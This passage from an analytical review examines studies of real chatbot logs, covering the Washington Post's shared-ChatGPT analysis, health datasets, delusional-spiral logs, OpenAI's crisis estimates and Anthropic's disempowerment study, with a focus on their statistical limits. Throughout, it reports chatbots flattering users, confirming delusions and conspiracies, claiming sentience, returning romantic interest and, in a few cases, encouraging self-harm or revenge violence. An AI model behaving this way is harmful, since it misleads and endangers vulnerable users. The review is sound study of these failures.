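This selection also makes trends hard to interpret. Harmful content became more common in the screenshots over time, but activity on the Character.AI forum surged in late 2022. The increase could come from a change in who was posting and which app they used, even if no app's behavior changed.

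### The Washington Post's analysis of ChatGPT

In November 2025, the Washington Post published an analysis of ChatGPT conversations that users had made public through share links. The newspaper started with 93,268 archived links and analysed about 47,000 conversations in English. People classified 500 of these by topic, and AI classified 2,000.

The finding that attracted the most attention comes from Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Has Problems Saying No*, which reports that ChatGPT began its answer with a word like "yes" or "correct" about 17,500 times, roughly ten times as often as with a word like "no" or "wrong".

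This ratio is weak evidence of sycophancy. People often ask questions to which they rightly expect the answer to be yes, such as whether it is normal to feel nervous before an operation. If the correct answer were no in one case out of eleven, a chatbot that was always right would produce the same ten-to-one ratio. To measure sycophancy, the Post would need to know how often ChatGPT said yes when it should have said no. A count of opening words also misses corrections that follow an initial "yes" and flattery that doesn't use the word.

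Individual conversations are better evidence that ChatGPT sometimes goes along with strange beliefs. One user asked about a link between Google's parent company, the film *Monsters, Inc.* and a plan for global domination. ChatGPT replied that the film was a coded disclosure about a "corporate New World Order". This was a bad reply if the user was sincere, but it may have been what they wanted if they were joking or testing the chatbot.

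In about 10% of the publicly shared conversations, people talked to ChatGPT about their emotions. OpenAI reports that under 3% of messages are of this kind. Gizmodo suggests the gap may come from different methods and from which conversations people share.

One difference in method is whether the analysis counts conversations or messages. If 10% of conversations are emotional, they are of average length, and a quarter of their messages are about emotions, then only 2.5% of all messages are about emotions. The Post and OpenAI could therefore both be right about the same set of conversations. Their definitions may also differ, for instance on whether a request for advice about an upsetting colleague counts. Chance could also explain a little of the gap. If the 10% comes from the 500 conversations that people classified, its 95% interval is about 8% to 13%.

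The two samples also differ. OpenAI's 2025 usage study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (not the later four-country study with the same title), used a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations, while the Post had only conversations that users had shared. If 3% of all conversations were emotional, they would make up 10% of the Post's sample if users shared them about 3.6 times as often as other conversations. Users could plausibly share touching or surprising exchanges that much more often, so the Post's 10% shouldn't be read as a rate of distress among ChatGPT users.

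The Post also quoted Lee Rainie, who directs a research centre on digital life at Elon University, on why people become attached to ChatGPT. He said it "is trained to further or deepen the relationship", according to Elon University's *Lee Rainie quoted in The Washington Post about emotional attachments and ChatGPT*. Shared conversations can't confirm this claim about how OpenAI trains its models. They can at most show that ChatGPT behaves as if it were trained this way.

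For the Post article *Doctor warns ChatGPT’s medical advice swings from ‘perfect 10’ to ‘scary’*, Fowler picked a dozen medical conversations from the 47,000 and asked Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, to grade the answers. The grades varied widely. One doctor's grades for 12 hand-picked conversations can illustrate good and bad advice, but a different dozen could have made ChatGPT look much better or worse.

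### Health questions in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M avoid some of this selection because users agreed to the release of their conversations in exchange for free access, rather than choosing memorable ones to share. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) searched both datasets for conversations in which people sought health information, and named the resulting dataset HealthChat-11K.

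The researchers first removed conversations that weren't in English or that the datasets labeled as toxic. An LLM then removed conversations unrelated to health, along with fiction and homework, which left about 37,000. A second set of instructions, with examples of what to exclude, cut this to 16,000. Removing duplicates and other unsuitable conversations left about 11,000, with 25,000 user messages. When an expert checked the LLM's decisions on a test set, 85% of the conversations it had kept were correctly included.

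The filtering makes the dataset better for studying ordinary health questions but worse for studying crises. Because the toxicity labels also cover self-harm, the team probably removed conversations from many of the people who most needed help. The remaining data also includes some students and researchers, because either could ask about a medical paper.

Two clinicians helped the team design labels for users' messages, and an LLM applied them. Users asked for information far more often than they described their own situation, except in mental health conversations, where they often described their main concern. Some users revealed important facts only later. One asked how to lower a lab result, then mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and said nothing could be done.

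For safety, the most important result is about leading questions, in which the user asks whether a particular treatment will work instead of asking what would help. These made up about 23% of messages asking for treatment recommendations. Two clinicians separately reviewed 75 of them. One judged the treatment inappropriate in 26 cases and the other in 28, but both judged it inappropriate in only 18 (24%). These counts give a kappa of 0.48, so they often disagreed about which treatments were inappropriate.

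If both estimates hold across the dataset, about 5% of the requests for treatment recommendations contain a leading question about a treatment that both clinicians would call inappropriate. A sycophantic chatbot might endorse the treatment, but Paruchuri and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. They labelled only the users' messages, because many of the replies came from models that were already obsolete. They describe one case in which a parent wanted to perform a medical procedure on their child at home. The chatbot said that only a professional should do it, but then explained how to do it.

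### Has anyone counted risky advice?

Few researchers, if any, have labelled the replies in WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M for risky health advice. The closest study of these datasets is *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, which uses an LLM to look for failures of every kind in 100,000 WildChat conversations. It found at least one failure in 63% of them, but a failure could be unrelated to health, such as a misunderstood request for a poem.

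In that study, users gave no overt sign that anything was wrong in 79% of the conversations with a failure. A company that waits for complaints would miss most of these failures. People often ask medical questions because they don't know the answer, so they may be especially unlikely to object to dangerous advice.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* counts risky advice in real conversations, though it uses donated chat histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found 15,555 health conversations and had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rate the safety of ChatGPT's replies from 1 to 7. They scored each conversation by its worst reply and called it high-risk if that score was 3 or lower.

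By this standard, between 20.6% and 26.3% of health conversations were high-risk, depending on the country. The median score was 6, so most conversations scored well. The high-risk rate was 8% to 12% for general health information but 40% to 48% for questions about managing a condition. More than half of the users who asked about health had at least one high-risk conversation. In one of the worst cases, ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been exposed to the disease.

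The researchers then gave the judge a profile of what each user had revealed in earlier conversations. In the 5,657 conversations where this was possible, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. It rose most for fitness advice, from 28% to 38% across the four countries without the profile to 55% to 68% with it, since a workout that suits a healthy adult can injure someone who has recently had surgery. ChatGPT may not have had access to those earlier conversations when it replied.

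All these figures depend on one LLM judge. One researcher read 128 conversations that the judge had rated high-risk and found a specific problem in each. But the researcher knew the judge's ratings and wasn't trying to label the replies independently, so this is weaker evidence than a blind review by clinicians. According to the paper, any risky replies the judge missed would only make the estimates conservative. That is true only if the judge wrongly flagged few replies, which would take a blind review to establish.

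Rating each conversation by its worst reply also gives longer conversations more chances to be rated high-risk. This may help explain why, surprisingly, the high-risk rate rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. The pattern remained after Roy Chowdhury and Garimella adjusted for question type and country. But they also suggest that newer models may sustain longer conversations. If so, the rate per conversation could rise even if no single reply became more dangerous.

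### Exploratory and confirmatory studies

Most of these studies are at least partly exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for patterns without deciding beforehand exactly what to test. In a confirmatory study, researchers write down a specific claim and how they will test it, then collect new data or open a dataset that played no part in forming the claim. Researchers discover problems nobody had thought of through exploration, but they also find patterns that are due only to chance.

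For *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, two researchers read WildChat conversations, developed eight types of failure from what they saw, and tried three ways of having LLMs apply them. They kept the one on which two models agreed most, with a kappa of 0.84 for whether a conversation had failed and how visibly. That method gave the models a summary of warning signs instead of the conversation. When the models read only the conversation, kappa was 0.62. Models that read the same summary will agree more easily, but if the summary is wrong, both models will be wrong too.

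Making many comparisons increases the chance of finding a false pattern. Suppose chatbots give bad replies to 10% of questions in each of the 21 medical specialties in HealthChat-11K, and a researcher reads 20 conversations from each. There is about a 60% chance that at least one specialty will have a bad-reply rate of 25% or more in the sample. If that specialty is cardiology, the researcher might conclude that chatbots are especially dangerous there, but in a fresh sample its rate would probably be close to the others.

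The donated health conversations may include an example of this. In Nigeria, 27.7% of women's conversations were high-risk, compared with 10.0% of men's, while the other three countries showed no clear difference. The gap is large, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared risk by both age and gender in four countries, and a few heavy users can contribute many conversations. A new group of Nigerian donors would provide a better test than further analysis of the same donors.

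An exploratory study can establish that a failure occurs, and may need only one conversation to do so. If the screenshot is genuine and the user hadn't set up the reply earlier in the chat, the "Goodbye" example shows that companion apps don't always respond safely to a suicidal user. Researchers can also describe the kinds of failure that occur, as Zhang and colleagues did with their six categories. But they can't tell how common a failure is among all users from conversations that people chose because they were striking.

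Researchers can guard against chance patterns by holding back part of their data. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026), a privacy study, used 251,230 LMSYS conversations for exploration and set aside 502,477 from other files to check whether the same patterns appeared. Researchers who study harmful replies could easily do the same.

A confirmatory study could, for instance, test whether chatbots are more likely to recommend an inappropriate treatment when the user asks a leading question:

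1. The researchers fix the codebook, the rules for excluding conversations, the sample size and the comparison, and publish them before looking at the new data.
2. They draw conversations at random from a part of the dataset that nobody used to develop the categories.
3. Clinicians label the replies without knowing which result the researchers expect.
4. The researchers report the planned comparison whatever it turns out to be, and label any other patterns they notice as exploratory.

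If chatbots recommended an inappropriate treatment in 20% of replies to open questions and 30% of replies to leading ones, researchers would need about 290 conversations of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would have to read somewhat more than that, because the detectors used to find relevant conversations make mistakes. In the routing study, about a quarter of the LMSYS messages that LLM judges labelled medical were not medical.

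A fresh sample protects against chance patterns, but not against selection bias. If the researchers drew their new conversations from WildChat, their results would apply only to the people who used WildChat's free service. To learn how often ChatGPT gives such advice to its users in general, they would need a random sample of those users' conversations, which only OpenAI can draw.

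## What do the logs of people who report harm show?

Even a large random sample of conversations would contain few people who lost touch with reality while using a chatbot. So for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and 13 colleagues collected the logs of 19 people who reported that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They use "delusional spiral" to mean a long exchange in which the user's false beliefs grow and the chatbot helps build them.

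### The 19 participants

The team recruited through a survey and through the Human Line Project, a non-profit that started in 2025 as families tried to understand what had happened to relatives in such spirals. Harrison Dupré reports in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* that people have submitted 350 cases to the group. Some participants had already appeared in news stories. Someone who still believes that their chatbot has come alive probably wouldn't answer a survey about psychological harm, so the sample leans towards people who have since changed their minds.

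The logs contain 391,562 messages from users and chatbots in 4,761 conversations. Among the messages in logs that identify the model, 81.0% come from conversations with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, and 11.8% from conversations with GPT-5. The GPT-5 conversations also contain sycophancy and delusions, but the team didn't have enough data to compare the two models.

The analysis omits some of the text in the conversations. ChatGPT saves each conversation as a tree, with a new branch whenever the user edits a message or asks for a different reply. The team kept one branch of each tree, normally the one the user had open last. If a user kept asking for new replies until the chatbot confirmed a belief, the analysed log would include the confirmation but not the replies it replaced. The team also left out hidden messages, such as system instructions, which can influence a reply.

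Nine participants developed pseudoscientific theories, and the chatbot's supposed sentience was a main theme in nine logs. Six participants used rituals, such as a special greeting to check that the chatbot was still the same being. One participant started by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. After the chatbot explained some physics wrongly, another came to believe they had invented a way to see the future and decided to inform space agencies. One participant died by suicide.

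### How the team labelled the messages

The researchers drafted 53 codes from the logs and from clinical questionnaires about psychosis. After three rounds of labelling messages and revising the definitions, they had 28 codes. Of these, 18 describe the chatbot's messages and 10 describe the user's. The codes cover sycophancy, the relationship between user and chatbot, delusional content, the user's mental health, and suicide and violence.

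An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read each message along with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well the message matched a code. A score of seven counted as a match for most codes, but the team required a nine for suicide, violence and a few others to reduce false alarms. Three messages is not much context, since a user may have set up a role-play fifty messages earlier. The researchers say they needed many revisions to get the judge to distinguish role-play from sincere statements.

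Seven of the researchers tested the judge by labelling 560 messages, with three people per message. For each code, they used 10 messages that the judge had flagged and 10 chosen at random. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.613 among the people and 0.566 between the judge and the human majority label. All seven already knew the codebook, so outsiders might agree less.

These averages hide a tendency to flag too much. Among the 280 random messages, the judge flagged 49 and the human majority flagged 25. A typical percentage in the study could therefore be about twice what human readers would have found, although the judge was much better on some codes than on others:

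| Code | Average share of messages per participant | Flagged test messages that people upheld | Kappa among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises, encourages or reassures the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 | 0.54 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 | 0.17 |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 | 0.74 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 | 0.79 |
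| User expresses a delusional belief | 15.5% | 8 of 12 | 0.53 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Chatbot encourages or helps with violence | 0.1% | 3 of 10 | 0.88 |
| Chatbot encourages or helps with self-harm | Under 0.1% | 3 of 10 | 0.48 |

If only 4 in 13 flagged messages ascribe grand significance, the true share is about 12% rather than 37.5%. With so few test messages, the true share could be from about 5% to 22%. People also agreed so little on this code that there may be no correct figure. The figure for claims of sentience is much more reliable.

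Two researchers read every message the judge had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal ones (85%) and 82 of the 133 violent ones (62%), and used only those in their results. This removed the false alarms but couldn't find messages the judge had missed. The judge would probably have missed someone using a private code, like the Ash user's, because the definitions covered only explicit statements and the cut-off was high.

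### What counted as sycophancy and delusion

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals* reports that chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages and that more than 45% of all messages showed signs of delusion. Both categories are broader than their names suggest.

A chatbot message counts as sycophantic if it matches any of six codes, which include restating the user's words and giving encouragement, both of which counsellors do deliberately. Telling a grieving user that their reaction is understandable would count, even though the chatbot isn't agreeing with anything false. The other codes, such as claiming that other people admire the user (3.6%) or explaining away evidence against a belief (2.7%), fit the usual meaning of sycophancy better. Nobody applied the same codes to ordinary users' GPT-4o chats, so it's unclear whether 70% is high for that model.

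The team's summary also lists restating as the most common sycophantic behaviour, at 36.3%, but encouragement (65.0%) and grand significance (37.5%) are both more common in the study's counts.

The delusion category includes metaphysical themes, which the judge found in 41.7% of chatbot messages, and chatbots' false claims about their abilities, such as a promise to keep information private. A user's question about whether the chatbot feels angry also counts toward the total. In 15.5% of their messages, users expressed beliefs that the judge considered delusional.

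The evidence about users' relationships with the chatbot is clearer. All 19 users wrote as if the chatbot had feelings or was conscious, and the chatbot claimed to have feelings or be conscious in all but one of the logs. Fifteen users expressed romantic interest in it. All 19 expressed a friendly bond, although the codes for friendship were among the least reliable.

### Nineteen people or 391,562 messages?

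One participant's log contains 121,415 messages, 31% of the total. The two longest logs make up 48%, and the five shortest make up less than 1%. A percentage calculated across all the messages therefore mostly reflects a few people.

Suppose the chatbot claims to be sentient in 50% of its messages to the heaviest user and in 10% of its messages to everyone else. The claim then appears in 0.31 × 50% + 0.69 × 10%, or about 22%, of all its messages, which describes a typical message. Averaging the 19 participants' own rates describes a typical participant instead, and gives (50% + 18 × 10%) / 19, or about 12%.

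This gap can be large, as it is for romantic messages. The judge flagged 45,086 chatbot messages as romantic. If chatbots wrote about half of all the messages, that is roughly 23% of chatbot messages, but the average of the participants' rates is 9.1%. The average is lower because romantic messages were concentrated in some of the longest logs.

The team mostly reports per-participant averages, even where it describes them as percentages of all chatbot messages. Averaging this way is sensible because it keeps one person from dominating the result. But it also counts the shortest log, with 125 messages, as much as the one with 121,415, even though a rate based on the shortest log's 60 or so chatbot messages is imprecise.

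The number of messages also makes the results look more certain than they are. Messages from one person resemble each other, so each new one adds little information. For n messages in equally long logs of m messages each, the number of independent messages that would be equally informative is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between participants. If ρ is just 0.05, the 391,562 messages are worth about 380 independent ones. The unequal lengths make this worse. Statisticians can measure the effect by squaring the total number of messages and dividing by the sum of the squared log lengths. The result here is 6.5, so for differences between people, a percentage of all messages is about as reliable as one from six or seven equally long logs.

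When the team analysed conversation length, it used clustered standard errors, which treat participants rather than messages as independent. This usually widens the confidence intervals but doesn't change the estimates, in which the longest logs still count the most. Clustered errors also tend to be too small when there are few clusters, as there are here with 19 participants.

### Do romance and claims of sentience prolong conversations?

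For each code, the team estimated how many more messages followed a message with that code than one without it:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the code, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed)

The ratio between the two is e^β₁. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Claims of sentience also predicted longer conversations, and Moore told Harrison Dupré that these too were about twice as long.

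The regression would give the same result whether or not the chatbot's romantic messages kept people talking. If a user's work conversations last 100 messages and their romantic ones last 1,000, then halfway through, 50 messages remain in a work conversation and 500 in a romantic one. Romance then predicts ten times as many remaining messages, even if the user always meant to spend the evening on the romantic conversation. The regression adjusts for the message's position but not for who the user is or what the conversation is about.

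The team also looked at what chatbots wrote soon after particular user messages. According to the summary, when a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it too in the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. These are odds ratios, which are larger than ratios of probabilities when the event is common. By the team's method, the chance that the chatbot expresses romantic interest in any three messages is about 31%. An odds ratio of 7.4 raises that chance to about 77%, or 2.5 times as high.

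That is still a large difference, and it is consistent with chatbots returning users' affection instead of declining it. But the comparison is with all the messages in the logs, including questions about work and physics, and a chatbot already playing a lover will write romantic messages whatever the user just said.

### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

After the 69 messages expressing suicidal thoughts or a wish to self-harm, chatbots acknowledged the user's pain in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. They encouraged self-harm or helped with it in 9.9%. After the 82 violent messages, they discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged or helped with it in 33.3%. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and threatened to kill people there. The chatbot suggested he first try to bring her back, and endorsed revenge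 if he still wanted it afterwards.

A case counts if the behaviour appears anywhere in the next three messages, which normally include two from the chatbot. One case can therefore contain both encouragement and discouragement. The team smoothed the percentages slightly towards the average for all messages. Undoing the smoothing gives 7 of 69 cases in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, and 28 of 82 in which it encouraged violence.

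The researchers checked the users' messages by hand but relied on the judge for the chatbots' replies. In the test, people upheld only 3 of 10 messages flagged for encouraging or helping with self-harm, and 3 of 10 flagged for encouraging or helping with violence. At that rate, the 7 self-harm cases here would shrink to about 2 and the 28 violence cases to about 8. The judge may well be more accurate just after a user has threatened someone, since a reply that sounds violent is then more likely to be about real violence. Still, these are the most alarming numbers in the study, and it is a pity that the replies weren't checked by hand, since two people could have read all 35 cases in an afternoon.

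The cases also come from few people. Only three participants sent more than four suicidal messages, and only two sent more than four violent ones. The 33.3% may mostly reflect how the chatbot responded to two users, so it isn't a good estimate of how ChatGPT responds to threats in general. Moore called these exchanges "edge cases" within the group, but "obviously concerning". They are strong evidence that the chatbots' safeguards sometimes failed badly in long conversations.

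### What participants said in interviews

Logs contain little about what users did away from the chatbot. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through a spiral. Moore also worked on this study. According to the team's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), the interviews began in November 2025 and lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The team had 15 participants by April 2026 but has published results only for the first nine.

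The accounts of people who report harm match the logs in several ways. People often began with practical or creative work and moved on to emotional support, role-play or grand theories. The chatbot praised their ideas, and some came to treat it as an intellectual authority. Several decided it was alive, and some became romantically attached to it without meaning to.

The interviews also revealed consequences that may not appear in a transcript. Participants lost sleep and money, and their relationships suffered. Some contacted outsiders about their discoveries or pursued patents, and some rejected their families' concerns. One tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the spiral, and another had no plans to stop using chatbots because they were too useful for work.

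This is weaker support than a clearly separate group would provide. Yang and colleagues recruited from an online community for people with such experiences, and many of those who gave their logs to Moore's team came from a support group, so some people may be in both studies. Community members may also have learned to describe their experiences in similar terms. The interviewees had since changed their minds, and may remember the chatbot as more manipulative, or themselves as more sceptical, than they were at the time. Logs and interviews are most useful when they come from the same person, because researchers can then check that person's memory of a conversation against the log and ask them whether a strange message was a joke.

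Brisson, who founded the Human Line Project, told Harrison Dupré that the findings were consistent with the group's 350 cases. This is some evidence that the 19 people are not unusual among those who seek the group's help, but the agreement isn't surprising because the group supplied many of the logs.

### Inference from people selected because of harm

These logs can be used like case reports in medicine, where doctors often learn about a rare side effect from a few detailed cases. They show what a bad case looks like, how a request for career advice can turn into a wedding plan, and which chatbot messages deserve a closer look. Researchers can then build tests from them, as Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) did in *DelusionEval*. Choosing people because of harm is an advantage here, because a random sample of 19 ChatGPT users would almost certainly have contained no delusional spirals.

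Because these logs come from people who reported harm, they can't be used to estimate how common such harm is. Nobody knows how many others had similar experiences and never came forward. The logs show delusions in 15.5% of user messages, but that rate is for people selected partly because they had delusions.

Researchers also can't identify risk factors without a comparison group. In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Suppose researchers collected logs from 19 unharmed users and found such claims in six. The odds of having seen one would be 18/1 among the harmed users and 6/13 among the unharmed users, for an odds ratio of 39. If 18 of the unharmed users' logs contained the claims, the ratio would be 1, and researchers could not use the claims to tell the two groups apart any better than chance.

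Any comparison group of unharmed users would have to use chatbots about as much as the harmed users did. If a chatbot claims to have feelings in one message in 1,000, a person who receives 100 messages has about a 10% chance of seeing such a claim, and a person who receives 10,000 is almost certain to see one. Many of the behaviours the team found in every log could be common in other logs of similar length.

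Comparisons within the harmed group can also mislead. Suppose a manic episode and an extremely flattering chatbot can each cause harm, and nothing else does. Every harmed person without mania will have had a flattering chatbot, while many of those with mania will not. A researcher who saw only these logs could conclude that chatbots flatter manic people less, even if mania had no effect on the chatbot.

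The logs don't establish whether the chatbots caused the delusions. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, writes that conversations can spin out of control as AI amplifies the user's distorted beliefs, and many of the logs fit that description. But a person who is becoming psychotic for another reason may also talk to a chatbot for hours, steer it towards their beliefs and get agreement. The team had no diagnoses, and it describes its findings as correlations.

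A follow-up paper, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), used logs from people with delusional thinking to model how the user's and the chatbot's messages influence each other, with effects that build up and fade over time. A model like this can estimate whether delusional messages from one side tend to precede those from the other, but it can't account for influences that don't appear in the logs, such as a week without sleep that the user never mentioned.

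## What have companies found in their own users' conversations?

OpenAI has used its logs, which outsiders can't sample, to estimate how many people talk to ChatGPT while suicidal, psychotic or unusually attached to it. Anthropic has searched its own logs for replies that could mislead Claude's users or make decisions for them.

### How many ChatGPT users are in crisis?

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for three groups of users.

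| Signs in the conversation | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the numbers at 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning or intent. One person can belong to more than one group, so the three groups together contained between 1.2 million people, with complete overlap, and about 3 million, with no overlap.

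The two suicide figures count different things. A user who writes that life feels pointless, without any sign of a plan, could add to the message figure but not to the user figure. OpenAI did not estimate how many users have these less explicit suicidal thoughts, but they probably outnumber those counted in the user figure.

The share of users who show signs of suicidal planning over a year also can't be worked out from the weekly figure alone. It could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people showed signs every week, to 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), if different people did each week. OpenAI would have to follow users over time to find the true figure.

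OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such low numbers considerably. Suppose the 0.15% is the share of users OpenAI's detector flags, and the detector catches 80% of true cases. If it wrongly flags one harmless user in 10,000, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a true share of about 0.18%, or 1.4 million people. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, the true share is about 0.06%, or half a million. OpenAI's announcement gives neither error rate.

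The estimates are also more than a year old. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than a billion people now use ChatGPT each week. If the share were still 0.15%, that would be more than 1.5 million people. But the share may have changed, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the user base has become more global and more diverse.

### Three measures of better replies

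In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that a new version of GPT-5 gave fewer undesired replies. It measured this in three ways that are easy to confuse:

- In production traffic, meaning replies to real users, it estimated how much the rate of undesired replies had fallen since the version of GPT-5 it released in August 2025.
- It ran the new and previous versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, and software graded the replies.
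- Psychiatrists and psychologists compared the new model's replies to challenging conversations with those of GPT-4o, an older model. They reviewed more than 1,800 replies in all.

The table shows how much undesired replies fell on each measure. OpenAI reported the test results as compliance rates, and the middle column is calculated from those rates.

| Area | Production traffic | Difficult test conversations | Clinicians' ratings |
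|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% (from 73% of replies to 8%) | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | 42% |

OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the 8% isn't the share of psychotic users who got a bad reply. Only production traffic could provide that number, and for production traffic OpenAI published the percentage fall in bad replies but not the starting rate. A 65% fall could be from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. If each of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning received one relevant reply a week, the first would leave 84,000 bad replies a week and the second 8,400. None of the three measures shows how often ChatGPT fails suicidal users.

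Clinicians saw less improvement than the automated graders, most clearly on emotional reliance. But the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the graders compared it with the August GPT-5. The gap may mean that clinicians were stricter or that GPT-4o was safer than the August GPT-5. Agreement among clinicians was also limited. If they sometimes mistakenly mark good replies as undesired, they do so for both models, which makes a real improvement look smaller.

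### Anthropic's disempowerment study

In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues published a study of conversations in which Claude might undermine a user's judgment. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered if the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that don't reflect their own values, or acts against their values.

Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, the study mostly measures the potential for these things to happen. A conversation has reality distortion potential if Claude confirms a user's belief that their neighbours are spying on them. It has value judgment distortion potential if the user asks Claude to decide whether they are a good person, and action distortion potential if the user lets Claude write every message to their girlfriend and sends each one unchanged.

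The team took a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. About 62% of conversations that week were with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The analysis had four steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. It also removed those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%.
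2. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each type of potential. It did the same for four "amplifying factors", which are treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and the user's vulnerability.
3. Opus wrote short descriptions of how Claude and the user had behaved.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions with text embeddings, and a model summarised each group. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from these summaries instead of reading the conversations.

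For reality distortion potential, the four levels are roughly as follows.

| Level | Claude's behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings |
| Mild | Flatters the user or lets a minor factual error pass |
| Moderate | Supports a questionable belief or gives biased information |
| Severe | Confirms a delusion or makes up information |

Opus rated reality distortion potential as severe in 0.076% of the sampled conversations, or about 1,140. It rated vulnerability as severe in about one in 300. The risk was much higher in personal conversations. About 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one type, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

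In one group of severe cases, users treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a conspiracy against them, and Claude emphatically agreed. In another, Claude affirmed users' claims to be prophets or divine beings. Sycophantic agreement led to distorted beliefs more often than fabrication did, and the problem usually grew during the conversation as users built on what Claude had confirmed. When users instead let Claude make value judgments for them, the pattern usually stayed stable throughout the conversation.

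Which problem looks most common depends on the severity cut-off. At the severe level, reality distortion potential was the most common of the three types. If moderate cases are included, action distortion potential is more common, with 13,172 conversations (about 0.9%) compared with 7,200 (about 0.5%) for reality distortion potential. Some of these conversations have little to do with a personal crisis, such as a moderate group in which people had Claude write complete news articles for them to publish.

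The figures for severe cases are also less certain than you would expect from the sample size. To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time, though the second test is lenient. Opus rated about 1% of the conversations that passed screening as severe for reality distortion potential. If it wrongly rated 1% of conversations as severe, that would be enough to produce all of those ratings, and 50 conversations are too few to rule that out.

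The group summaries make it unlikely that all the severe cases are false alarms, but the ratings clearly contain errors. For instance, Opus labelled some users as treating the AI as an authority when they were ordering Claude to call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues say their results offer a broad picture rather than precise rates.

### From potential to actual harm

Sharma and colleagues compare the potential for disempowerment to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about their illness. This creates a risk, but the patient is not disempowered if the doctor acts in the patient's interest.

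The study calls a risk "actualized" when it became real. To find these cases, Opus looked for signs that users had acted on a false belief or regretted following Claude. It found actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, actualized action distortion in 0.018%, and no actualized value judgment distortion. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of theories that Claude had supported, and most still believed the theories. Others had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and then wrote that it hadn't sounded like them.

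Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to say so. Users who don't realise that they have been misled show no regret. False alarms, however, would raise the rates. Opus looked for actualized harm only where it had already found moderate or severe potential. The 0.048% is about 720 conversations, or one in ten of the 7,200 with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. If Opus wrongly saw signs of harm in one in ten of those, it would have found about as many cases even if none were real. The team had tested this step on only a handful of real examples.

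The 0.076% and the 8% are rates of conversations in which AI could undermine users' judgment, not of those in which it did. Summaries of the study can easily lose this distinction. For example, Anthropic's page about the research, *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), is described in one line as finding "how often AI undermines users' autonomous judgment".

### Do users like these replies?

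Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that Claude's users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways they seemed to regret.

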